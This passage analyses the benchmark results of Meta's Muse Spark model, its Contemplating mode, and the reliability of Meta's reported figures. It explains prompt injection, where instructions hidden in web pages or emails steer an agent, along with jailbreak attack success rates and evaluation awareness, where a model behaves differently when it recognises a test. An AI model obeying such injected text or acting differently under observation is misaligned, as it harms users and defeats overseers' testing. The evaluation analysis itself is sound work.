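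With too large a penalty, the model would learn to give up early on hard problems. If λ were 0.15, the correct answer after 10,000 tokens would earn −0.50, less than the −0.15 for the quick wrong one.

On some tests, such as the mathematics competition AIME, Meta observed three phases during training. The model first improved by reasoning for longer. The penalty then led it to solve problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta calls "thought compression". After that, its solutions grew longer again and its results improved further. Shorter reasoning was especially useful to Meta because it planned to offer the model to billions of users.

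The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* treats the independent token counts as support for Meta's efficiency claims. The counts confirm that Muse Spark used few tokens, but they don't show that the penalty was the reason. Measuring the penalty's effect would require comparing Muse Spark with the same model trained without it. Meta described the saving only as "significantly fewer tokens".

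## Where did it trail, and which gaps did Meta admit?

Muse Spark was weakest at coding, long tasks that require tools, and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Meta admitted the first two weaknesses on launch day. It also published the ARC-AGI-2 score, which was 34 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but did not list it among the gaps.

Meta admitted to gaps in one sentence of its technical launch post, which said it was still working on "current performance gaps, such as long-horizon agentic systems and coding workflows". A long-horizon task has many steps that depend on each other and may take a person hours. Meta listed agentic tasks among Muse Spark's competitive areas in the previous sentence, so the agentic weakness it admitted was limited to long tasks. Alexandr Wang was vaguer, writing on X of "certainly rough edges we will polish over time", according to VentureBeat.

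Meta gave more detail three weeks later in its safety report. One question was whether Muse Spark could speed up AI research so much that safety testing would fall behind. A low score is reassuring here, so Meta had little reason to play down the model's weaknesses. Meta concluded that the model's skills in software, machine learning and research were "too constrained" for the sustained, creative work needed to speed up research that much.

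### Coding

Meta published the first two rows of this table, and the third comes from Artificial Analysis.

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.0 | 75.1 | 68.7 | 65.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 77.4 | – | 80.6 | 80.8 |
| Coding Index | 47.5 | 57 | 56 | – |

Muse Spark trails GPT-5.4 by 16 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks. By the formula for right-or-wrong answers, that gap is about 2.3 standard errors, large enough to count as clear. Its gaps to Gemini (1.4 standard errors) and Opus (0.9) are too small to count as clear. The formula overstates the uncertainty here because Meta averaged Muse Spark's score over 15 attempts at each task, which removes much of the random variation.

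Differences between harnesses are a bigger worry, because on coding tests Meta used its rivals' published scores wherever they existed, and each company may have chosen tools that suited its own model. But Muse Spark also trailed on Terminal-Bench Hard when Artificial Analysis ran every model in the same harness. It scored 45.5%, behind GPT-5.4, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is cheaper than Opus.

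Muse Spark's shortfall is milder on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software. It trailed Opus by 3.4 points, which is only about 1.3 standard errors on a 500-problem test. On problems that would take a person more than an hour, its score fell to 42.9%. Meta treats about 50% on this subset as the sign that a model has the basic engineering skill to progress toward automating AI research. Meta gave no rival scores for the subset, so it is unclear whether Muse Spark's drop was steeper than theirs.

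The Coding Index is a weighted average of Artificial Analysis's coding tests. *Life After Llama* lists Sonnet 4.6 at 51, so Muse Spark trailed it here as well, although it was ahead of Sonnet on the full Intelligence Index. The Coding Index appears to be identical to the Coding category of the Intelligence Index. In version 4.1, Artificial Analysis gave its terminal test 16% of the total and SciCode 8%, a ratio of two to one. Muse Spark scored 51.5% on SciCode, and the same ratio applied to its two coding results gives:

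(2 × 45.5 + 51.5) / 3 = 47.5

That is exactly its Coding Index, whereas equal weights would give 48.5.

Muse Spark scored 52.2 on version 4.0 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis, 4.6 points behind GPT-5.4. Coding accounted for about 2.4 points of that gap, or about half, because it made up a quarter of the index and Muse Spark trailed GPT-5.4 by 9.5 points in that category.

### Office work and customer service

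On GDPval-AA, models produce office documents and an LLM judge picks the better of two submissions. Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark an Elo rating of 1427 at launch and GPT-5.4 a rating of 1676. With a deficit of 249 points, the Elo formula predicts that Muse Spark would win this share of their comparisons, counting a tie as half a win:

1 / (1 + 10^(249/400)) = 1 / (1 + 4.19) ≈ 19%

The judge should therefore prefer GPT-5.4's files about four times out of five. Against Sonnet 4.6, rated 1648, Muse Spark's expected share is 22%. Gemini was far lower at 1320, and with a lead of 107 points Muse Spark should win about 65% of the time:

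1 / (1 + 10^(−107/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.54) ≈ 65%

Other launch figures differ slightly. VentureBeat reported that Meta's chart listed Muse Spark at 1444, GPT-5.4 at 1672 and Opus 4.6 at 1606. Meta took its numbers from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, probably on a different day. On Meta's figures, Muse Spark would win 21% of comparisons with GPT-5.4 and 28% with Opus. Some reports mistakenly attributed Sonnet's 1648 rating to Opus.

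This result also counted toward the Intelligence Index. The 249-point gap converts to about 12.5 percentage points on GDPval-AA, which seems to have made up half of the Agents category, or an eighth of the index. Muse Spark's score of 68.5 on the firm's separate Agentic Index suggests this weighting, because it is close to the plain average of the model's two agentic results. The gap would therefore be worth about 1.6 index points. Together with the coding gap, it would mean that the weaknesses Meta admitted account for most of Muse Spark's deficit to GPT-5.4, about 3.9 of 4.6 points.

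They explain much less of the deficit to Gemini. Muse Spark lost about 2.1 points to Gemini on coding but regained about 0.7 by doing better on office work. Gemini led by 5.0 points overall, which leaves about 3.5 to explain. Most of that must have come from the General and Scientific Reasoning categories, because Muse Spark had little room to lose points on the remaining agentic test.

That test was τ²-Bench Telecom, where Muse Spark scored 92%. A run succeeds only if the simulated customer's phone service works at the end. Artificial Analysis used program-generated tasks about lost service and problems with mobile data and picture messages. Each run could take up to 100 steps, but the faults were of known types and the model had a fixed set of tools. GDPval-AA is much more open, since the model has to decide what a good spreadsheet or report should contain. Most leading models scored high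 on the telecom test, so 92% did little to set Muse Spark apart. Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a banking version in June.

### Security and machine learning

In Meta's security tests, Muse Spark nearly matched its main rivals on knowledge but trailed Opus by a wide margin on practical tasks. It scored 89.8% on WMDP-Cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, while its three main rivals scored between 90.1% and 90.5%. On Cybench, it solved 65.4% of the hacking challenges on a single attempt, compared with 93.0% for Opus. On CyberGym, which uses vulnerabilities in real software, it scored 43.5% to Opus's 66.6%.

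Anthropic published the Opus figures itself and ran only 37 of Cybench's 40 challenges. Even if Opus had failed the other three, it would have scored 86%, more than 20 points above Muse Spark. Meta said that Muse Spark's agentic security skills were below those of its peers.

Machine learning was harder to judge. On MLE-Bench, a model enters past competitions from the website Kaggle, where it must prepare data and train its own model. It wins a medal if its entry would have ranked high enough among the human competitors. Meta used 30 competitions and gave each model a powerful graphics processor and up to 24 hours per competition. Muse Spark won a medal in 15.8% of its attempts, far below the 60% that Meta regards as a sign of sufficient engineering ability.

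Opus scored 52.0% and Gemini 40.7%, but when Meta read the records of their runs, both models seemed to have recalled winning solutions in some competitions, so their scores probably overstate their skill. GPT-5.4, which had no such warning, scored only 18.6%. Its lead over Muse Spark is about one standard error, so the two were level here, although GPT-5.4 was far ahead on Terminal-Bench.

Muse Spark submitted its final entry after an average of 3.95 hours, with about 20 hours left. Meta took this as a sign that the model had limited ability to do open-ended work on its own. The penalty on thinking time during training may also have taught the model to finish early, but Meta did not test that explanation.

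AIRS-Bench covers a longer stretch of research, with 20 tasks from recent machine-learning papers and no starting code. A score of 0 matches the worst working solution, and 1 matches the best published human result. Muse Spark averaged 0.65, compared with 0.74 for both GPT-5.4 and Opus and 0.78 for Gemini. Only 88% of Muse Spark's runs produced a working solution, compared with 99% or 100% for the others.

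Failed runs may account for much of the difference. If Meta counted a failed run as zero, Muse Spark's working solutions averaged 0.65 / 0.88, or about 0.74, the same as GPT-5.4's. Muse Spark also beat the best human result on 5 of the 20 tasks, as many as each rival did. Its best research work was thus about as good as theirs, but it failed more often to produce a usable solution.

### Puzzles and science questions

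Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden rule has changed them. The model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, so the benchmark is neither a coding test nor a long task. Meta used the 120 public puzzles and allowed two attempts at each.

Muse Spark scored 42.5% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 76.5% for Gemini and 76.1% for GPT-5.4, according to VentureBeat, which called the test "a notable weak point". Those percentages correspond to 51 puzzles for Muse Spark and about 92 for Gemini. The gap between them is 5.7 standard errors, clearer than any of the coding deficits. Version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index did not include ARC-AGI-2, so this weakness did not affect Muse Spark's score of 52.

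The result is consistent with Muse Spark's good scores on charts, because the hard part of the puzzles is finding the rule rather than reading the picture. The training penalty may again be part of the cause, since a solver may need to try and reject many rules, and a model that has learned to reason briefly might settle for a wrong one. Brief reasoning can't be the full explanation, though, because Gemini used about as few tokens as Muse Spark on the Intelligence Index and still did well on the puzzles.

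Muse Spark trailed by much less on GPQA Diamond. Meta reported a score of 89.5%, three to five points below its main rivals and ahead of only Grok 4.2, at 88.5%. Artificial Analysis measured Muse Spark slightly lower, at 88.4%. On Meta's figures, Muse Spark missed about 21 of the 198 questions, compared with about 14 each for GPT-5.4 and Opus and 11 for Gemini.

Meta introduced its list of gaps with "such as", so it did not claim the list was complete. Still, the launch post said Muse Spark was competitive in reasoning, and it showed the ARC-AGI-2 result only in the chart.

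### What long tasks demand

A model that answers a single question can make a small slip without affecting the next question. In a long task, later steps build on earlier ones. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *q*, that the steps are independent and that the model can't repair a mistake. The chance of completing *n* steps is then:

P = qⁿ

On the desktop-computer test OSWorld, *n* can be large. Tasks in the original version take about 30 tool calls on average. Meta gives a median of about 318 calls for OSWorld 2.0, or 1.6 hours of work for a person.

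| Success per step | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 73% |

Two models that perform almost equally on single steps can therefore perform very differently on long tasks. Real agents do better than this calculation suggests because they can notice an error and go back, a skill that multiple-choice exams hardly test. In OSWorld 2.0, some tasks also change their goal halfway through, and others require the model to ask the user for information. The model must also judge when the job is finished, which Muse Spark seems to have done poorly on MLE-Bench.

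Muse Spark also trailed its rivals on AgentDojo, which tests resistance to prompt injection. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in web pages, emails or files in the hope that an AI agent will read and obey them. The attacks succeeded 11.7% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 3.0% against Gemini, 2.0% against GPT-5.4 and 0.2% against Opus. Meta acknowledged this gap in its safety report. It treated the result as a baseline for future products because, in April, Meta AI did not let the model act through outside tools that users had connected.

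### Did Muse Spark trail because it was small?

Muse Spark's size doesn't explain its weaknesses well, although Meta described it as small and was developing larger models. A model stores facts in its weights, so a small one would normally struggle with factual recall, but Muse Spark was about 20 points ahead of GPT-5.4 and Opus on the short factual questions of SimpleQA Verified. GDPval-AA also provides little evidence that larger models are better at office work, since Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rating than Opus 4.6.

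Better evidence came in July, when Meta released Muse Spark 1.1. Meta described it as an update built on the April model, so it was probably not one of the larger models then in development. The first three tests below consist of questions, and the last two are practical security tasks.

| Test | April model | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| WMDP-Chem | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| ProtocolQA | 87.3 | 88.0 |
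| Cybench | 65.4 | 92.9 |
| CyberGym | 43.5 | 59.0 |

Scores on questions rose by less than two points, partly because they had less room to improve. Scores on practical tasks rose by 27.5 and 15.5 points. Changes in the test setup may have contributed, but such large gains within three months suggest that the April model was held back more by a lack of training in agentic work than by its size. Size may still have mattered for the hardest tasks. On CyberGym, version 1.1 remained about 20 points behind the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had also improved since April.

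Meta's next updates also focused on coding. Weiss reported in July that, by Meta's account, version 1.1 beat Google's latest Gemini on coding benchmarks. For version 1.2, released in August, Meta "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" and trained the model together with Muse Code, its new coding agent. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), took the release as more evidence that handling long sequences of tool calls had become a model's most important quality. Version 1.3 followed on 2 September, again with improvements in coding and agentic tasks, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

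## How much did the multi-agent Contemplating mode add?

Contemplating mode raised Muse Spark's score on Humanity's Last Exam by seven to eight percentage points in Meta's own tests. With tools, the gain put it level with GPT-5.4 Pro. The gains were smaller in a June report, averaging about two points across seven tests of scientific and security knowledge. Artificial Analysis measured Muse Spark's Intelligence Index score of 52 without the mode.

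### From several solutions to one answer

According to Meta, several agents in Contemplating mode first work on the same problem in parallel. They then revise their solutions over a number of rounds, and a final step combines the results into one answer. Meta graded only that final answer, unlike pass@5, which counts a problem as solved if any of five attempts is correct.

Meta did not say how many agents or rounds Contemplating mode used, or how the final answer was chosen. The method of choosing greatly affects the success rate. If three agents each have an independent 40% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, but the chance that at least two are right is only 35%. A perfect judge of solutions would therefore nearly double a single agent's success rate, while a rule that needed two correct agents would lower it. Agents that run on the same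 model also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of having several.

The usual way to get more out of a reasoning model is to let one agent think for longer, which makes the user wait. Parallel agents can do more work in the same time. If *k* agents each write *T* tokens in each of *r* rounds, and the final step takes *A* tokens, then:

Total computation = krT + A

Waiting time = rT + A

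Total output and waiting time can both be measured in tokens, assuming that all agents write at the same speed. If eight agents work in parallel, each writing 5,000 tokens in each of three rounds, and a final step adds 5,000, the system produces 125,000 tokens, but the user waits only as long as one agent takes to write 20,000. One agent writing all 125,000 would take about six times as long.

Meta claimed that this approach gave "superior performance with comparable latency" (waiting time), but that claim doesn't cover the amount of computation. In the example, a single agent with the same waiting time would use less than a sixth as much. In June, Meta acknowledged in its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) that the mode needed "substantially more inference-time compute" (computation spent on answering). Muse Spark's low token count on the Intelligence Index therefore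 doesn't measure Contemplating's efficiency.

### Humanity's Last Exam, with and without tools

The text of Meta's launch post gives the mode's score on Humanity's Last Exam as 58% and doesn't mention tools. AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, which collects developers' published results, lists the score as 58.4% with tools. Meta's launch comparison lists 50.2% without tools.

The table sets each company's ordinary model beside its mode for hard problems. The companies reported nearly all of these scores themselves.

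| System | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, Thinking | 42.8 | 50.4 |
| Muse Spark, Contemplating | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think | 48.4 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8 | 52.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 43.9 | 58.7 |

The Deep Think scores match those in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, and There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the score for Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools. Meta reports 43.9 for GPT-5.4 Pro, probably from its own measurement. OpenAI's figure was slightly lower at 42.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use*.

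Contemplating added 7.4 points without tools and 8.0 with them, or roughly 185 and 200 more correct answers out of 2,500. Both gains are more than five standard errors, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain them. They are also larger than the gains from competitors' modes. Deep Think scored 4.0 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools and 2.0 with them, while GPT-5.4 Pro scored 4.1 and 6.6 above GPT-5.4. This doesn't show that Meta's method was better, since the companies may have used very different amounts of computation. Meta had also trained Muse Spark to reason briefly, which may have left more room for improvement.

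Without tools, Contemplating was clearly ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, but its 1.8-point lead over Deep Think was about 1.3 standard errors, too small to count as clear. With tools, it was level with GPT-5.4 Pro and five points, or about 3.6 standard errors, ahead of Deep Think.

That last lead is less certain because the two systems used different tools. Meta gave its model a command line and a browser, and blocked four websites where the model might have found the answers. Google gave Deep Think search and code execution, and used its own blocklist, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) does not give in full. A better search tool, or a leaked answer that one blocklist missed, could account for some of the five points. The scores without tools are a better guide to reasoning, and those were close.

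AI Stats also lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.1% with tools, about the same as Deep Think, although Opus was an ordinary model. Claude Mythos Preview, which was still not generally available, scored 64.7%, well above Contemplating mode.

### Why 58% and 39.9% are not comparable

*Life After Llama* gives Artificial Analysis's 39.9% for Thinking mode and then, immediately after it, Meta's 58% for Contemplating. Comparing the two figures makes it look as if Contemplating added 18 points, but the mode accounts for less than half of that gap.

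| Change | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, Thinking, text questions only | 39.9 | – |
| Meta's test, Thinking, all questions, no tools | 42.8 | +2.9 |
| Contemplating switched on | 50.2 | +7.4 |
| Tools added | 58.4 | +8.2 |

Artificial Analysis evidently tested without tools, because its scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were much closer to the ones their developers reported without tools than to the ones they reported with tools.

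The mode's gain on Humanity's Last Exam also wouldn't have changed the Intelligence Index much. That test and two others together made up a quarter of version 4.0. If the three had equal weights, a gain of 7.4 points would have added about 0.6 to the index. The mode might have raised other scores too, but Artificial Analysis doesn't mention it in its launch article.

Meta also rolled the mode out gradually. Willison (2026) did not find it on meta.ai on launch day, and the safety report in which Meta approved its release within Meta AI is dated 3 June.

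By August, newer versions of Muse Spark had made up much of the difference without Contemplating mode. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Muse Spark 1.1 at 45% on Humanity's Last Exam and version 1.2 at 44%, four to five points above the April model in Thinking mode.

### Research problems, physics and programming

FrontierScience is an OpenAI benchmark with two parts: olympiad-style problems with short answers, and open-ended research problems. According to *FrontierScience*, the paper that introduced it, experts wrote a 10-point marking guide for each research problem. GPT-5.2, the best model in the paper's first tests, scored 25% on the research problems.

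Contemplating scored 38%. The Decoder lists OpenAI's figures as 36.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 33.0% for GPT-5.4. The gap between Contemplating and GPT-5.4 Pro is too small to rank them, because even on a test of 1,000 problems its standard error would be more than two points.

The comparison with Deep Think was weaker still. Meta ran its own system eight times on each problem and averaged the results, but ran Deep Think only once, through Google's website. Averaging eight runs cuts random variation to about a third of a single run's (1/√8), so Deep Think's result depended much more on chance, which was as likely to raise it as to lower it. A website also gives testers less control over settings and instructions than an API does. For its own score, Meta did use the same judge model and judge prompt as an outside evaluation.

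For physics, Meta used the three theory problems from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad. Contemplating produced three solutions to each. Human graders marked them blind, using guidelines based on the official scoring, and subject experts validated the results. This was more careful than using an LLM judge, but nine solutions to three problems are a very small sample. If each problem counts equally, losing 30% of the marks on one lowers the total by 10 percentage points.

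Google reported 87.7% for Deep Think on the same problems, and Meta used that figure in its comparison. But Google DeepMind averaged eight runs and used Gemini to mark them, while humans marked Muse Spark. Independent experts confirmed that Deep Think had reached gold-medal level, which is less precise than an exact score. A stricter or more lenient marker could easily shift the result by several points, so the test can show that a system is good at olympiad physics, but not which of two strong systems is better.

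Meta's methodology lists FrontierScience and the Olympiad only for Contemplating, not for Thinking. The results on these tests are therefore useful for comparing the mode with its competitors, but they don't measure how much it added to Muse Spark.

Meta doesn't appear to have published a Contemplating score for LiveCodeBench Pro, although its methodology includes the benchmark for both Thinking and Contemplating. That score could have been more informative, because coding was one of the model's admitted weaknesses. Meta had the model write C++ solutions to problems from April to June 2025 on the programming contest site Codeforces, ran them against the full set of hidden tests and averaged the results of four attempts per problem.

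Google's results suggest that such a mode can help with contest programming. Google DeepMind lists a Codeforces rating of 3455 for Deep Think and 2512 for Gemini 3 Pro, though a newer underlying model may account for part of the difference.

### What Meta measured in June

For its June report, Meta tested Contemplating mode as it ran inside Meta AI, a chat service in which users could not connect their own tools. Meta was checking for new risks, so the tests covered biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It compared the mode with ordinary models, not with Deep Think or GPT-5.4 Pro.

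| Test | Thinking | Contemplating | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 54.4 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 48.0 |
| Virology (VCT) | 49.7 | 51.9 | 49.5 | 46.9 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 55.7 | 60.9 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| WMDP-Bio | 88.4 | 90.3 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| WMDP-Chem | 85.6 | 87.2 | 81.0 | 85.6 |
| ProtocolQA | 87.3 | 93.7 | 77.5 | 89.9 |
| WMDP-Cyber | 89.8 | 91.1 | 91.0 | 90.5 |

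Scores rose on six of the seven tests and fell on one. The largest gain was 6.4 points on ProtocolQA, in which the model looks for errors in laboratory procedures. That score counts only the questions a model chose to answer, so it would also rise if the model skipped more of the hard ones in Contemplating mode. Scores on the three WMDP tests had little room to rise because they were already near 90%. Those tests also mostly measure knowledge, and although several agents can check each other's reasoning, they can't supply facts that the underlying model never learned.

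Meta compared the mode with Claude Opus 4.6 on only one of these capability tests, WMDP-Cyber, where Opus scored 90.1%, a point below Contemplating. On MASK, which tests whether a model stays honest under pressure, Contemplating scored 82.5% and Opus 82.4%. Muse Spark scored higher without the mode, at 89.1%, and Meta suggested that the instructions built into Meta AI might explain the drop.

In Meta's tests, Contemplating was much harder than Opus to trick into helping with cyberattacks. At least one of 22 attack templates worked on 7.2% of the harmful requests put to Contemplating, compared with 31.7% for Opus. Meta cautioned that this was not a like-for-like comparison. It tested its own system with the safety filters of a consumer product and reached Opus through a business API, where the filters may be looser.

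On practical hacking tasks, Meta assumed that Contemplating was no better than Thinking, which had trailed Opus by a wide margin. It based this partly on a small experiment with some of its hardest hacking challenges. At every budget tested, from $10 to $500 per challenge, repeated, independent attempts by ordinary Muse Spark succeeded more often than a parallel system similar to Contemplating.

This is compatible with the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. In a hacking challenge of this type, the solver has to find a hidden piece of text, so a successful attempt is easy to recognise and there is little need to combine answers. An exam question has no such signal, so the system has to decide which of its solutions to trust. The experiment does show that coordinating agents can be a worse use of money than trying again. Meta published no comparison at equal cost for Humanity's Last Exam, so it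 is unclear how much of the eight-point gain came from the agents working together and how much from the extra computation.

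## How far can Meta's own figures be trusted?

Meta's figures for Muse Spark held up fairly well. On three tests that Artificial Analysis also ran, its scores differed from Meta's by less than three percentage points. Meta's rules for comparing models also mostly favoured its rivals. But some of Muse Spark's leads were no bigger than the difference between the two sets of scores. Meta also had a poor record, because a year earlier it had promoted Llama 4 with a score from a different version of the model.

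### The Llama 4 dispute

The website LMArena rates models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In its April 2025 launch post, Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, which was not the version people could download. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta correctly labelled the model as experimental but did not mention that the results did not apply to the downloadable version.

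LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental model tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The site then added the released version, which came 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions and that the experimental one on LMArena was optimised for chat. LMArena had not expressly banned customised models, and it changed its rules afterwards.

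A more serious accusation came in an anonymous post, which appears in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. The writer claimed to have resigned because Meta's leaders had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into Llama 4's training, which could let the model score well by remembering the answers. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president of generative AI, called such claims "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*.

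In January 2026, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. This supports the complaint about the experimental version and suggests that the practice went beyond LMArena. It does not support the claim about test sets, which still rests on the anonymous post. LeCun was leaving to found his own company and, as The Decoder put it, "isn't holding back", so he was hardly neutral, but LMArena's evidence does not depend on him.

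LeCun also said Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. Muse Spark came from a new division with new leaders, which is some reason to expect better practice. But a repeat would have been harder to detect, because outsiders could not download and test Muse Spark the way LMArena had with Maverick.

### Which way the comparison rules lean

On most tests, Meta's policy of using the better of a rival's two scores, its developer's and Meta's own, worked against Muse Spark, which had only Meta's. This is true even if both measurements of the rival are fair. Suppose each varies by chance around the true score, with a standard deviation of σ. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the higher score will on average be too high by:

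σ / √π ≈ 0.56σ

If the standard deviation is one point, the rival gains a little over half a point. It can gain more if one of the two test set-ups suits it better. The rule doesn't help a rival whose developer never published a score on the test, because Meta's measurement is then the only one.

Meta took some care with those measurements. In ScreenSpot Pro, a model sees a screenshot and must give the position of a button or other element. A model that gives the vertical coordinate first will fail almost every question if the tester expects the horizontal one first. Meta followed Google's documentation and read Gemini's answers with the vertical coordinate first. It suspected that Grok 4.2 used a different coordinate system from the test's, so it left out Grok's result. Where models could use tools on this test, Meta tried to give each one the kind that helped it most.

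On coding and agentic tests, Meta used published scores for rival models where it had them and ran the models in its own harness where it didn't. It warned that its tools and instructions might not suit other companies' models and that the results might not reflect their best performance. Meta could, however, adapt Muse Spark and the harness to each other.

This matters most for DeepSearchQA, one of the three tests on which Muse Spark ranked first. Meta chose the search engine and browser tools, and its July report on Muse Spark 1.1 shows that it measured Gemini's score itself. Gemini might have done better with tools chosen by its own developer, so Muse Spark's five-point lead is less reliable than the same lead would be on an ordinary question test.

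### Repeated runs, repairs and judges

Meta normally gave a model one attempt at each problem, but it averaged several runs on some tests, including four on GPQA Diamond and SWE-Bench Pro. Unlike picking the best run, averaging reduces luck without inflating the score. Suppose a model has a 50% chance on 20 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions and always gives the same result on the rest. The standard deviation of a single run is then:

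√(20 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 198 ≈ 1.1 percentage points

With four runs, it falls by half, to about 0.6 points.

Meta also repaired some faulty tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, it fixed three problems on which the reference solution failed, as Google had done for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two more that failed on Meta's own machines because they needed internet access. These five are 1% of the benchmark's 500 problems, so fixing them added at most one point to Muse Spark's score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Meta repaired one task of 89, worth at most 1.1 points. Muse Spark trailed the leaders by 3.4 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 16 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so the repairs did not affect its place.

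The ARC-AGI-2 scores come from public puzzles, which may have been in the training data of any of the models. A leak would have raised Muse Spark's score, so it cannot explain the model's poor result of 42.5%. The rivals' scores are less certain, because a model that had seen more of the puzzles would have gained a larger advantage. Scores on the public set also should not be compared with results on hidden puzzles.

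Leaks could affect other public benchmarks too, and the anonymous accusation about Llama 4 is most relevant here. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* acknowledges that public material from some tests might have been in the model's training data. Meta had kept the MLE-Bench competitions out of two stages of training. Its methodology for the launch benchmarks contains no such assurance, so readers had to trust that the company had filtered out the test questions.

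LLM judges are a smaller worry. All the judges that Meta named came from OpenAI, including GPT-4o for SimpleVQA. If a judge favours models from its own developer, the beneficiary here was GPT-5.4. Judges also make ordinary mistakes. Let *a* be the share of correct answers that a judge marks wrong, *b* the share of wrong answers that it marks right, and *p* the model's true score. The measured score is then:

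b + (1 − a − b)p

With *a* at 2% and *b* at 5%, a true score of 86% becomes 85%, and a true gap of four points between two models becomes 3.7. Mistakes that affect all models equally therefore shrink the gaps between them but leave the order unchanged. But the order can change if a grader has more trouble with one model's way of writing. In April 2025, Artificial Analysis raised Llama 4's scores after changing how it read the model's answers, according to The Decoder.

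Vals AI, another firm that tested Muse Spark, printed an error margin beside each benchmark score, ranging from about 0.3 to more than 5 points. Meta's chart had no error margins, so readers could not tell a clear lead from a tie.

### Where Meta's scores meet independent ones

Three of Meta's launch scores have a counterpart from Artificial Analysis.

| Test | Meta | Artificial Analysis | Difference |
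|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 80.4 | 80.5 | −0.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 89.5 | 88.4 | +1.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 42.8 | 39.9 | +2.9 |

The scores on MMMU-Pro are practically identical. The difference on GPQA Diamond is about two questions, which luck could easily explain.

The two scores on Humanity's Last Exam are harder to reconcile. Only Meta's test included the 342 questions with images. Meta's score corresponds to 1,070 correct answers out of 2,500, and the independent score to 861 out of 2,158. For the image questions to account for the whole difference, Muse Spark would need to have answered 209 of them correctly, or 61%. The table gives the same calculation for two rivals, using their published scores.

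| Model | Developer's score, all questions | Artificial Analysis, text only | Implied score on image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 42.8 | 39.9 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 44.7 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 28% |

The implied scores are rough, since an error of one point in either measured score shifts them by six or seven points. Still, 61% is implausibly high. Muse Spark was good with images but scored slightly below Gemini on MMMU-Pro. If it had matched Gemini's 43% on the image questions, its score on the full exam would have been about 40.3%, or 2.5 points below Meta's figure. Differences in the prompt, the judge or the permitted answer length might explain the remaining 2.5 points. Meta could also have inflated the score deliberately, but then it would probably have added more than three points and reported MMMU-Pro less accurately.

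The difference was large enough to reverse the order of Muse Spark and GPT-5.4. Meta's figure put Muse Spark three points ahead of OpenAI's published score for GPT-5.4, while Artificial Analysis put it 1.7 points behind.

Meta's figures could be off by a similar amount on tests with no independent counterpart, including CharXiv Reasoning, HealthBench Hard and DeepSearchQA, the three on which Muse Spark ranked first. A three-point error would nearly erase its 3.6-point lead over GPT-5.4 on CharXiv. It would more than erase its leads of 2.7 points over GPT-5.4 on HealthBench Hard and 1.1 points over Opus 4.6 on DeepSearchQA. It would hardly matter for larger gaps, such as the 22-point lead over Gemini on HealthBench Hard.

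Meta's chart includes independent results for GDPval-AA and τ²-Bench Telecom that Meta copied from Artificial Analysis's leaderboards, so their match with those leaderboards can't confirm the accuracy of Meta's own testing.

For Muse Spark 1.1 in July, Meta took more of its scores from outside organizations, including Vals AI and Scale AI. Meta owns 49% of Scale, so Scale's results for SWE-Bench Pro and MCP Atlas, a test of using software tools, are less independent than they appear.

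### When the model knows it is in a test

Muse Spark itself can also distort a result if it recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and usually detect it by reading a model's reasoning.

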